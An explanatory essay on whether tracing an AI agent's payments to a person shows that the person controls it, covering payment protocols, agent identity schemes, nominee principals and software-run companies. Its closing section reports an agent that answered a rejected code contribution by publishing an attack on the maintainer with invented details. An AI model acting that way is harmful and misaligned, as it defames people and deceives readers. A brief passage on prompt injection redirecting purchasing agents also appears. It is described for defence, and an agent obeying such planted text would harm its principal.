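# Tracing an AI agent's money to a person, and whether that person controls the agent

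## What is the difference between tracing an agent to a person and that person controlling it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal somebody has set. It may spend money along the way, for example to order groceries, book a flight or restock a shop. Usually a person or firm opened the account, put money into it or signed the authorisation, and banks and courts can often find out who did. That does not establish whether the person or firm chose the purchase, knew about it or could have prevented it.

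Traceability is the ability to link an agent's action to an identified person afterwards. Control is the ability to direct the agent, understand what it is doing and stop it in time. People tend to confuse the two because in ordinary shopping the person named on the card is also the one deciding to buy. When software does the buying, a purchase can be traced to a person who does not control the software.

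### How software comes to spend money

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a typical agent as a language model with software that lets it break a large task into smaller ones, store and retrieve information, and call outside tools such as search engines and payment services. An agent can give a payment service the user's credentials and complete a transaction. The user no longer specifies each step. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, users delegate outcomes to agents, whereas they delegated clicks to older software.

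A customer can give an agent the power to spend in several ways. The crudest is to give it a card number. JPMorgan Chase blocks purchases made this way, but agents already pay with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, replaces the card details with a payment token, so the agent can pay without seeing the card (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). A customer can also share a bank login, which lets the agent act inside the account much as the customer would. For cryptocurrency, the customer can share a wallet key, a secret code that lets whoever holds it authorise payments. Kolt notes that researchers have also begun testing whether agents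 can set up a Bitcoin wallet for themselves. A firm can also give an agent its own funded account or card, which Mercury, a financial platform for businesses, started offering in August 2026. A human creates the card, and the agent uses it without anyone approving each transaction, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported.

Four parties are involved with such an agent. The principal is the person or firm that the agent acts for and that its money traces to. The operator runs the software around the model, writing the standing prompts, connecting the tools and setting the limits. A principal with some technical skill may also be the operator, but often the operator is a company whose service the principal has signed up for. The model developer trained the underlying model. The payment provider, which may be a bank, a card company or a wallet service,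 moves the money and can refuse to move it. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that several of these parties steer the agent before the user types anything, which makes it hard to say who the principal is in the legal sense.

The legal sense of "principal" includes control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of agency law, says that an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". (It also says that a computer program cannot at present be a legal agent, only an instrument of the person who uses it.) On a payment record, the principal is whoever opened or funded the account, whether or not they control the agent. The word can therefore suggest that somebody has checked that this person is in charge, even when nobody has.

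### Directing, understanding, stopping

Each part of control needs its own evidence. A principal directs an agent if changing the principal's instructions changes what the agent buys. The natural test is to change an instruction, for example by telling the agent to stop buying glassware, and see whether the orders stop. A spending limit is a weaker kind of direction. With a Mercury card, the company chooses the budget, the eligible merchants and the spending categories, the system declines anything outside them, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. These rules restrict what the agent can buy but don't ensure that a permitted purchase makes sense. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family holiday with a $5,000 budget, for which the agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user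 authorised the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the family still doesn't get the holiday it wanted.

A principal who understands an agent can roughly predict what it will do with the next order, explain why it placed the last one, and say where it is likely to go wrong. This is difficult because the agent will often have worked from information that the principal never saw, a problem Kolt discusses using the economic term "information asymmetry". The payment provider may know even less. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

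A principal can stop an agent's purchase only if noticing it, deciding to stop it and freezing the card together take less time than the purchase takes to become irreversible. Suppose a freeze takes effect within a minute, but the principal reads alerts once a day and the supplier ships within the hour. The principal cannot stop the order, even though the freeze works. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this difficulty in 1960, in a passage that Kolt quotes, as machine action "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete.

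A principal can have any one of these abilities without the others. For example, a principal may shut off an agent without understanding its behaviour, and an engineer who reads the logs a week later may understand every purchase but be unable to undo any of them.

Approving each purchase lets the user stop the agent from buying something, but the user may not fully understand what they are approving. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a security check on every purchase as a main feature of the product. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with something like a face or fingerprint scan, without which the purchase doesn't go through. How much the user understands depends on what they bother to read and on what the screen leaves out, such as a cheaper supplier that the agent passed over. The arrangement may also be temporary. Steele reports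 that the eventual goal is for the agents to have more control, and Wagman thinks the safeguard neither will nor should last, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster.

### One shop, four arrangements

Take a woman who owns a small kitchenware shop and has an agent that buys stock from an account holding $5,000.

In the first arrangement, the account is in her name, so the agent can be traced to her. She also controls it. She has told it which suppliers to use and what margins she needs. It sends her each proposed order with the sales figures behind it and waits until the afternoon before committing. One morning it proposes 300 enamel mugs, because mugs sold fast last week. She knows that a new café bought forty of them for its opening and that this will not happen again, so she cancels the order.

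In another version of this case, the account, card and name are the same, but the owner no longer watches the agent. She set it up in spring, accepted the default settings and has not opened the dashboard since. The alerts go to an inbox she no longer reads. At three in the morning the agent orders the 300 mugs on a no-returns deal, and by the time she finds out, most of the $5,000 is gone. She is as traceable as before, but she does not control the agent, because with the alert going unread she had no way of stopping the order in time. Nothing in the bank's record of the payment distinguishes her from the careful owner in the first arrangement. She may well be at fault for neglecting the controls she had, and a court might take that view, but she still could not have stopped the order that night.

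A person can also control an agent without being traceable. Suppose she pays from a cryptocurrency wallet that no bank or exchange has linked to her, and supervises the agent as closely as in the first arrangement. She picks the suppliers, questions the orders and cancels the mugs. If she has the agent cheat a supplier, the supplier can trace the money only to a wallet address, not to her, which makes this arrangement useful to fraudsters.

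In the last arrangement, she funds the same anonymous wallet, starts the agent on a server she has paid for two years in advance, then sells the shop and forgets about the agent. It keeps buying until the money runs out. A supplier with a complaint could not find her, and she is not monitoring what the agent does. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor whom Kolt quotes, compares neglected agents to space junk, meaning satellites put into orbit and then forgotten.

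The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the term "thin identity" for tracing every action an AI takes to some human principal, much as Know Your Customer rules tie financial transactions to identifiable people. Thick identity, by contrast, picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals. Perfect thin identity would rule out the two arrangements with the anonymous wallet, but it would not distinguish the owner who cancelled the mugs from the owner who slept through them.

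### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have studied the question of control, at first with weapons in mind. In the debate over autonomous weapons, many states and campaigners came to agree that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes one. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can defeat the first requirement, since an agoraphobic may see every reason to go out and help someone in the street and still be unable to. Brainwashing defeats the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through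 which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A system meets this condition only if it would have behaved differently had those reasons or facts been different. A run of good results does not establish this. For example, an image classifier sorted wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A stock-buying agent can fail in the same way, if the condition is extended from moral reasons to a shopkeeper's commercial ones. Suppose the agent reorders whatever the supplier's website marks as popular, and those goods happen to sell in her shop too. Its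 orders will look sensible for months, but it would have placed the same orders if she had wanted something quite different.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may legitimately hold them answerable for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who is in no state to be responsible at the moment of the crash but was when they chose to drink.

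"Tracing" means something different in payments than it does for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. In payments, tracing a purchase to the shop owner takes only an account record with her name on it. In their sense, tracing succeeds only if it reaches someone who understands what the system does, which no account record can show. They insist that tracing is much more than a way to find someone to blame, because it requires people "capable and motivated to take active steps to prevent unwanted outcomes".

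They also describe how the tracing condition can fail when nobody means any harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The same can happen with the shop's purchasing software. The company that operates it knows that it sometimes mistakes a case of twelve for a single item, but assumes that customers check their orders. The owner knows that she pays for whatever arrives, but assumes that the software counts correctly. When she needs 25 mugs, it orders 25 cases. The bank can immediately trace the payment for 300 mugs to her, but nobody meets the tracing condition.

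The account doesn't exactly test whether a principal controls an agent, because any human along the chain can supply the control. A system could pass because it tracks the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even if the person whose money it spends has no control over it. Neither condition explicitly requires a power to stop the system. An agent can also meet both conditions while doing wrong. For example, a shop owner who knowingly has her agent buy counterfeit pans is in control of it.

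The account is most helpful in correcting the common idea that control means having a human in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a human's presence is not enough, since the human may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also argue that a human doesn't have to take each decision as it comes up, provided that the people behind the system understand it and confine it to work it can handle. On that view, a shop owner who gives her agent a short supplier list and a low spending limit, and who knows its weaknesses fairly well, may have more control than one who approves forty orders a day by thumbprint.

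### Before and after the loss

After a loss, tracing an agent to a person identifies someone an unpaid supplier can sue, a bank can bill or a prosecutor can charge. Some forms of legal responsibility require little more than that. Tort liability and strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone was careless, can rest on fairly simple causal control over events, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The inattentive shop owner may therefore have to pay the supplier for the mugs even if no one was in a position to prevent the order.

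Preventing a mistaken order takes control over the agent. Having an owner's name on file may make her more careful, if she expects to bear the loss and can do something about it. But the order for 300 mugs will be stopped only if someone notices the mistake and cancels it before the supplier ships, or has already set a limit that blocks it.

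## How is an agent's payment traced to a person, and what does the record prove?

An ordinary card payment leaves a record of the account, seller, amount and time. That record seldom shows what the cardholder authorised an agent to buy, because merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains the card industry's technical specifications, has released a draft framework to address this.

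The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is meant to put the cardholder's instructions into the record. Google launched it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported. The current version, 0.2, covers purchases made while the user is away. Google's example is buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Google has donated the protocol to an industry standards association, the FIDO Alliance (2026), which is basing its own specifications on it and a design from Mastercard, so details may change. The sample agents published with AP2 still use mock payment companies.

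### One order of mugs

The woman with the kitchenware shop wants 25 white enamel mugs, but her supplier has run out. She tells her agent to order them when they come back into stock, even if she isn't around. Under the procedure in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go as follows.

The name that the payment is traced to comes from her bank, which checked her identity when she opened the account. AP2 assumes that she already has an account and, where necessary, a digital credential, which in this case her bank has issued to her phone. The credential comes with a private key, which stays on the phone and produces signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. A signature is valid only for the exact document that was signed, so changing a price or a quantity later invalidates it.

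Before she leaves, the agent drafts two mandates, which state what she authorises. The checkout mandate names the supplier, the item and the quantity. The payment mandate names who may be paid and the maximum amount, which is $5,000 here because she left the limit at the account balance. At this stage both mandates are "open", meaning that they set conditions for a future purchase. They also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the agent's private key. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. A trusted surface, which is a program that contains no language model, displays the terms. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the phone signs the mandates.

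The mugs are back in stock at three o'clock on Thursday morning. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier's system returns a signed checkout for 25 mugs at $14 each, a total of $350. The agent then writes a "closed" version of each mandate for this one purchase and signs both with its own key. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the checkout, a short string computed from the checkout that changes if any part of it changes. This stops anyone from attaching the authorisation to a different basket.

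The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider verifies the signatures, confirms that $350 to this supplier is within the limits, and releases a payment token. The supplier receives the token and the checkout mandates and compares the basket with what the owner allowed. AP2 requires conventional code to make these checks, even at a company that uses a language model to deal with customers. If the code encounters a condition it does not recognise, the check fails, but the supplier can then ask the owner to approve the basket herself.

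The supplier's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and sends the charge to the bank for approval. The money then moves as it would for any card purchase. The processor signs a payment receipt, and the supplier signs a checkout receipt. For privacy, the supplier's documents describe the goods, while the wallet's describe the payment. In a dispute, an investigator can match the two sets using the hash of the checkout.

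If the owner had been awake and at her phone, she could have looked at the finished basket and signed the closed mandates herself, and the agent would have signed nothing.

None of these documents has to contain her name. In AP2's example of a payment credential, the phone discloses the last four digits of the card, the card network and an identification number for the credential. A seller of digital goods, who has no delivery address, would have to ask the credential's issuer who holds it. AP2 therefore lets the seller identify the credential, and the bank's original identity check links that credential to a person.

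### What each signature covers

| Who signs | What the signature covers | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The checkout: items, prices, total and any terms included, such as the returns policy | The supplier offered these goods on these terms |
| Owner's phone, or the company that provides the agent | The open mandates: permitted items, quantities, sellers and amounts, plus the agent's public key | Someone with access to the signing key approved these limits for this agent |
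| Agent | The closed mandates: hash of the checkout, payee, amount and card | Software with access to the agent's key authorised this purchase |
| Supplier | The checkout receipt | The supplier accepted or refused the order |
| Payment processor | The payment receipt | The payment succeeded or failed |

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the rest of the purchase when AP2 handles the payment, requires the checkout mandate to include the seller's signature. Whoever signs the mandate therefore also signs the seller's signed offer, so neither side can later change the price.

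The owner does not always sign her approval herself. AP2 lets the company that provides the agent show her the terms in its own app, collect her approval and sign with the company's key. The sample open mandates in the documentation carry a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1". The signature then proves that the company vouches for her approval. The company has to obtain proper consent and keep the key where the agent cannot reach it, but a merchant cannot tell from the signature whether it did either. If the owner later denies having approved anything, the evidence will be in the company's records, and the company may itself be at fault.

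### Checking the agent as well as the person

A merchant may also want to know what sort of software is placing the order. AP2 lets merchants refuse agents they don't trust, but doesn't specify how to decide which to trust. "Know Your Agent" checks, named after banks' Know Your Customer rules, can help them decide. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes these schemes as giving agents a public identity and a reputation that others can consult before dealing with them. It also describes how companies that sell identity software register every agent and tie it to a verified human or organisational sponsor.

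The mug supplier might use such a check to find out which company runs the agent, whether a verified business backs it, and whether other suppliers have complained. That would help the supplier decide whether to accept the order. It would learn much less about whether this owner is supervising the agent, since an agent can earn a good reputation with thousands of attentive customers and then work for someone who never checks on it.

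A reputation is also of little use if someone can change the software behind it. If an operator replaces the program and keeps the key, the new program inherits the old one's reputation. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a key proves only possession, not who is operating the agent or which code is running, and proposes a remedy.

The system has three parts. The owner stores biometric data in the agent's configuration, and the agent activates only for a person who matches it. She also proves through an approved institution that she is a real person, then registers the agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The ledger entry links her pseudonymous account to the agent and to a commitment to its code, a short string that is computed from the program and serves as the agent's identifier. Finally, when the agent deals with a merchant, it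 supplies a credential listing what she has permitted it to do, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the merchant confirm that a computation ran correctly without seeing its private inputs.

In slightly simplified notation, the merchant computes Verify(*vk*, *C*, *x*, *y*, *π*). Here *vk* is a public verification key, *C* the commitment to the registered program, *x* the public input, *y* the output and *π* the proof. The function returns 1 if the proof shows that this program produced that output, and 0 otherwise. In Lin and colleagues' design, the agent's proof must also cover the check on the owner's identity. Verification took milliseconds in their prototype.

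Lin and colleagues want every consequence of an agent's actions to trace irrefutably to its owner, because an AI system cannot bear legal responsibility. Their scheme would make it much harder to swap the program or to use someone else's agent. But an unaltered program can still buy the wrong thing, because what an agent buys depends on what it reads as well as on its code. The biometric match shows that the owner was present for the check, but it is no evidence that she knew about an order the agent placed hours later.

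### Hiding the person from everyone but a court

Binding Agent ID conceals the owner's name, but its public ledger still shows which agents belong to the same account. He et al. describe a Chinese national system that completely hides the link between agents and people from businesses. The system splits the information needed to trace an agent to its owner between two government agencies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national online identity service, knows who the shop owner is but not which agent is hers. The State Information Center knows which reference number the agent is linked to but not whose number it is. Other services receive different numbers for her, so the center cannot use its number to track her elsewhere.

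She has to prove her identity only once. For each new agent, she registers a public key and accepts a credential that links the agent to her. The mug supplier can then verify that the agent is linked to a real, identified principal without learning who that principal is. If the agent defrauds the supplier, a legal authority can compel the centre to disclose the number and the ministry to identify the person.

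No cryptography keeps the two halves apart. He et al. acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, and claim only that doing so leaves a procedural record at each agency. How much protection that gives depends on the country's courts. Two of the four authors work for institutions that help run the system. The paper predates the system's public launch, which was scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, so it describes a design and has no performance measurements.

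He and colleagues also make an argument that applies outside China. They say public reputations and close monitoring are useful but don't give a person harmed by an agent anyone to sue, since one could "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". To identify a defendant, they argue, the law needs a reliable way to trace the harmful action to the agent, and the agent to a definite person or firm.

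### How the trail breaks

Shared credentials can make it impossible to tell which agent took an action. Say the shop owner has one agent for stock and another for advertising, and gives both the same card number. The bank can trace a strange $900 charge to her, but its record does not show which agent made it. A shared bank login can be worse, because the bank's log may not show that software was involved. AP2 ties each open mandate to an agent's key, which solves the problem as long as every agent has its own key. If an operator runs fifty copies of an agent with the same key, nobody can tell from a signature which copy made it.

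When an agent serves several people, it may be easy to identify what the agent did but hard to tell which of them it acted for. Six shops might share a purchasing agent to get bulk discounts. The agent combines their orders and pays from the account of whichever shop signed the mandate. If a pallet of unwanted glassware arrives, the payment record identifies the shop that signed, but another shop may have ordered it. To find out, the shops would need a separate log of who asked for what.

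Sometimes the record is missing. AP2 specifies what the mandates and receipts contain, but leaves others to decide how long to keep them and how to retrieve them. According to the documentation, an automatic way to fetch the checkout mandate would be very useful, but the current version lacks one. A bank that has only the payment documents may see that $4,200 went to a supplier without knowing what the money bought. The Chinese system can also have gaps. According to He and colleagues, a service that does not require accountability may accept an agent's requests without signed proof of identity, in which case the identity system has nothing to trace.

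The trail can also break when one agent delegates to another. The shop's agent might have one sub-agent compare suppliers and another make the payment. To trace the payment back to the owner with confidence, an investigator needs a signature for each handover. The owner authorises the main agent, the main agent authorises the paying agent within the same limits or narrower ones, and the paying agent signs the purchase. Mandates could in principle pass from agent to agent this way, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't cover it. If the main agent lends its key to the paying agent instead, the record will look as if the main agent bought the mugs.

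The Chinese system handles sub-agents more loosely. A sub-agent that uses the same connection server as its parent inherits the parent's link to the principal without separate registration, according to He and colleagues. Investigators can still trace its actions to the right person and bill them, but the inherited link does not by itself identify which sub-agent acted, and therefore which program to repair.

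Who can fix these faults depends on where the agents operate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Where one organisation governs all the agents, it can change any of them, so a shop owner who runs her own agents can give each a separate key. Where several organisations share an environment, they depend on agreed rules, so the six shops would need a rule about logging requests. On the open internet, no central authority can impose either remedy. The framework lists agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that its proposed controls depend on.

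### When the record is complete

A complete record can still describe a purchase that nobody wanted. Suppose the agent is ordering the 25 white mugs and again mistakes a case of twelve for a single item. The supplier sells both under the same title but with different product codes, and the agent puts the code for the case into the mandate. An AP2 mandate lists a permitted item by code and title, so the owner's phone may show her only a product code, "Enamel mug, white" and a quantity of 25. She approves it. At three in the morning the agent orders 25 cases, or 300 mugs, for $4,200. The code matches the mandate, the total is under her $5,000 limit, and every signature is valid.

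The record of this order shows what the supplier offered and at what price, that software with access to the agent's key accepted the offer, and that the purchase fell within the signed limits. If the owner accused the supplier of sending too many mugs, the supplier could easily refute her. AP2's documentation goes further and treats verified mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That is a reasonable claim about what appeared on the screen, provided the trusted surface worked properly. But the mandates don't prove that she read the terms, because pressing her thumb to the phone produces a valid signature whether or not she did.

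A person who reads every word of an open mandate may still not foresee the order her agent places. By signing the mandate, she accepts in advance any purchase that fits it, including some she would have refused. AP2 defines conditions on such things as items, quantities, sellers, amounts, payment dates and how often the agent may buy, but none on returns or delivery times. Developers can add their own conditions, but a deal that forbids returns would pass unless one of those conditions ruled it out.

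A third party may have caused the purchase through prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or product listing redirects an agent. AP2's designers assume that nobody can fully prevent this, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the signed limits to contain the damage. If a dishonest supplier used prompt injection to induce an order within those limits, the record would look just like that of an honest sale.

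The record contains some evidence of whether the owner was present. If the agent signed the closed mandates, the owner did not sign for that basket. In AP2's sample purchase of a $199 pair of trainers, the open mandate is valid for an hour, and the agent signs the payment 13 seconds after the mandate is issued. An owner who has just approved the mandate is probably still nearby, but if it lasted a week, she could be asleep or on a plane when the agent pays. Her own signature on the purchase would be better evidence, but it would still show only that somebody unlocked the key. That person might be an employee whose fingerprint is also registered on the phone, or someone using a borrowed identity.

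The mandates do not show whether she could have prevented the order, including whether an alert reached her or how long she had before the supplier shipped. AP2 recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates and stresses the importance of notifying users, but a purchase can pass every check even if the agent does neither.

An investigator tracing the mistake with the mugs would want to see the owner's original request. The mandates have no set place for it, and AP2 aims to keep conversations with agents private. If the operator has kept the chat log, it will show that she asked for 25 mugs and that the agent wrote down 25 cases. If the operator has deleted the log, the main surviving evidence of what she wanted will be the mandate the agent drafted for her.

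## When is the person on record not the one in charge?

An unbroken trail from an agent's purchase can still lead to someone who has almost nothing to do with the agent. A nominal principal is a person or firm that is on record as the principal but neither directs the agent nor can stop it. The kitchenware shop owner who ignores her alerts comes close to being one, but she can still log in and give the agent new instructions. Many nominal principals can't, because they don't have the password or don't know the agent exists.

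### How people become nominal principals

Some people are paid to be the person on record. Suppose a man whom suppliers no longer trust wants an agent to buy cookware on credit. He pays an acquaintance $200 a month to open an account in her name and approve the agent's mandates with her fingerprint. The bank has checked a real person's identity, the signatures are hers, and she answers when the bank calls. But he writes the agent's instructions and receives the alerts. She could ask the bank to freeze the account, but she has no way of knowing when she should. A supplier who sues her may find she has little money.

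Someone who rents out a verified identity passes the bank's checks once, hands over the phone and passwords for a fee, and may never learn that an agent is using the account. Whoever paid for the identity can resell the account, and after a year the person on record may not know who has it.

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes a similar trade in companies. Businesses called corporate service providers set up "shelf companies" in advance and sell them later. American law at the time did not require the seller to check the buyer's identity or keep a record of the sale. A Justice Department official quoted in the paper told the Senate in 2009 that investigations often ended with a seller who had sold the company long before and had no record of the buyer.

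An employee can become a nominal principal without anyone being dishonest. Some "Know Your Agent" schemes require a verified sponsor for every agent, so a firm with 400 agents might enter its operations manager as the owner of all of them. She would need about 67 hours a week to check each one for ten minutes. She may have no authority to switch off the sales department's agents, and her name may stay on the register after she changes jobs.

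Other people on record did control their agents at first. The owner who started an agent on a prepaid server, then sold her shop and forgot about it, had chosen the agent's first suppliers herself. Her control faded as she stopped checking on the agent and lost the login, but the account record did not change.

### Owners and controllers in company law

Governments have spent decades trying to find out who is behind companies, and one lesson is that they need to ask separately who owns a company and who controls it. A register of shareholders would list a retired founder who owns all the shares in a firm, but not the son who runs it. It would also miss a bankrupt businessman who gives all the orders at a company whose shares are in his wife's name.

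The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, asks countries to identify a company's "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control it. If nobody qualifies through ownership, a bank following the standard looks for someone who controls the company by other means. If it finds no one, it records a senior manager. The bank therefore always has a name on file, but the manager may be taking orders from someone the bank never found.

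Nominee directors exploited the same weakness in company registers. A corporate service provider supplies a director, whose name goes on the public register. The director privately signs either a promise to act only on the customer's instructions or a power of attorney that lets the customer run the company. In November 2012, the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that 28 such directors, most of them British, had fronted more than 21,500 companies. That is an average of nearly 770 each, far more than one person could direct.

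Looking up the shareholders often didn't help, because the shareholders could be companies too. In LoPucki's example, investigators in one country get a second country to name a company's shareholders, which turn out to be companies registered in a third and a fourth country. The service provider might know who the customer was, but if the provider was a lawyer, attorney-client privilege could keep that information from investigators.

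Providers were supposed to check their customers' identities, and the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they did. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), they posed as consultants who wanted an untraceable company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries. Some emails suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing. In 48 percent of their replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding providers of the rules made them no more likely to comply.

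The experiment measured whether providers asked customers for identity documents. A provider could have passed by collecting a certified passport from a front person, so the results probably understate how easy it was to hide who would run the company.

The FATF tightened its standard in 2022 and now expects countries to make nominees disclose whom they act for, to license them, or to ban them. American law has moved less steadily. When LoPucki wrote in 2018, proposals to make American companies disclose their beneficial owners had been stalled for a decade. The Corporate Transparency Act became law in 2021. Its reporting rules took effect in 2024 and covered anyone who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of a company or exercised "substantial control" over it. If five friends each held 20 percent, none would count as an owner under the 25 percent test, but the one who made the important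 decisions would count under the control test. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so the rules now apply only to foreign companies registered to do business there.

Like the old company registers, most records of an agent's principal list whoever opened the account or signed the mandate, but have no separate entry for the person who writes the agent's instructions or can shut it down. Adding one would show who is in charge in the operations manager's case, if she answered honestly, but the cookware buyer's acquaintance would enter her own name again.

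### A company with nobody in it

A nominee director usually takes orders from another person. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that American law permits a company with no human in charge. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a common American form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in a private operating agreement.

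In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) sets out the method in four steps. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular piece of software decides. Next, the founder transfers to the LLC the software and any equipment the software needs. Finally, the founder resigns, which leaves the LLC with no members but still able to own property and make contracts.

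If the shop owner had done this with her purchasing agent, the mug supplier would have a contract with a real company. It could sue the company and perhaps collect whatever money was left. But it could not find a member who could tell the agent to stop, because the company would have no members. The company might not need a bank account either. Bayern originally argued that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without an account in the name of any person or firm.

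The law could still reach such a company. Bayern accepts that regulators could prohibit some of its activities and that the state might dissolve it. If somebody sued the company and it could not hire a lawyer, it would lose by default.

Matthew Scherer makes the main legal objection in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018). According to Bayern, Scherer argues that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members in some circumstances, and that Virginia's statute provides for LLCs that have no members when they are formed. He argues that if the definition allows a gap, a court can't use it to decide how long the gap may last. But New York sets a default time limit for finding a new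 member, which suggests that its legislators expected any vacancy to be temporary.

The founder could avoid this argument by creating two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and resigning from both. Each company would then have a member, but not a human one.

Bayern also describes a company whose many human members cannot control it. The founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to join. The operating agreement says that 990 of them must agree before anyone can change the company's rules or make a new business decision. For another small payment, twenty of them promise to vote against everything, so no proposal can get more than 980 votes. An official who asked for the members' names would receive a list of 1,000 real people. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asked whether this company really differs from one with no members.

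For anyone trying to stop the agent, an LLC with a figurehead member differs little from one with no member. The dispute over Scherer's objection therefore matters less than it first appears, because even if a court ruled that every LLC needs a member, the founder could hire a figurehead or invent one. Bayern notes that operating agreements are private, so someone would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it in court. According to Bayern, Scherer appears to accept that such arrangements could work in practice. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern says that they "already work today" and would be very hard to prevent.

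LoPucki accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. LoPucki predicts that companies run by software would thrive first in crime, because nobody can imprison the software and the company gives it an identity to trade under. A ban in one country would not achieve much, since a company can often move its registration abroad. Six of the eight jurisdictions that LoPucki surveyed offered at least one way for companies to move both in and out. Bayern notes that US states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that chartered it, so one permissive state would be enough to make such companies possible.

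Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would manage and identifiable humans would have to own. Every valid action would carry the company's digital certificate, making it traceable to the owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Requiring human owners would rule out a company with no members, but would not by itself rule out an owner who had taken $200 to sign the forms. Such an owner could say, perhaps truthfully, that they could not have prevented the harm.

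### The case of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners.

The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that it had researched his past work and searched the internet for personal information. The attack accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

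Shambaugh could not find out who was responsible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers without registering. It had also used Moltbook, a social network for agents, which required only an unverified X account. Shambaugh asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and suggested that anyone unsure whether the agent was theirs should check. In his second post, he reported that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed it.

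The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement reproduced in Shambaugh's fourth post, they described the agent as a kind of social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had given it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and told it to schedule its own work and keep a blog, so they could read what it was doing instead of getting messages. They also switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did.

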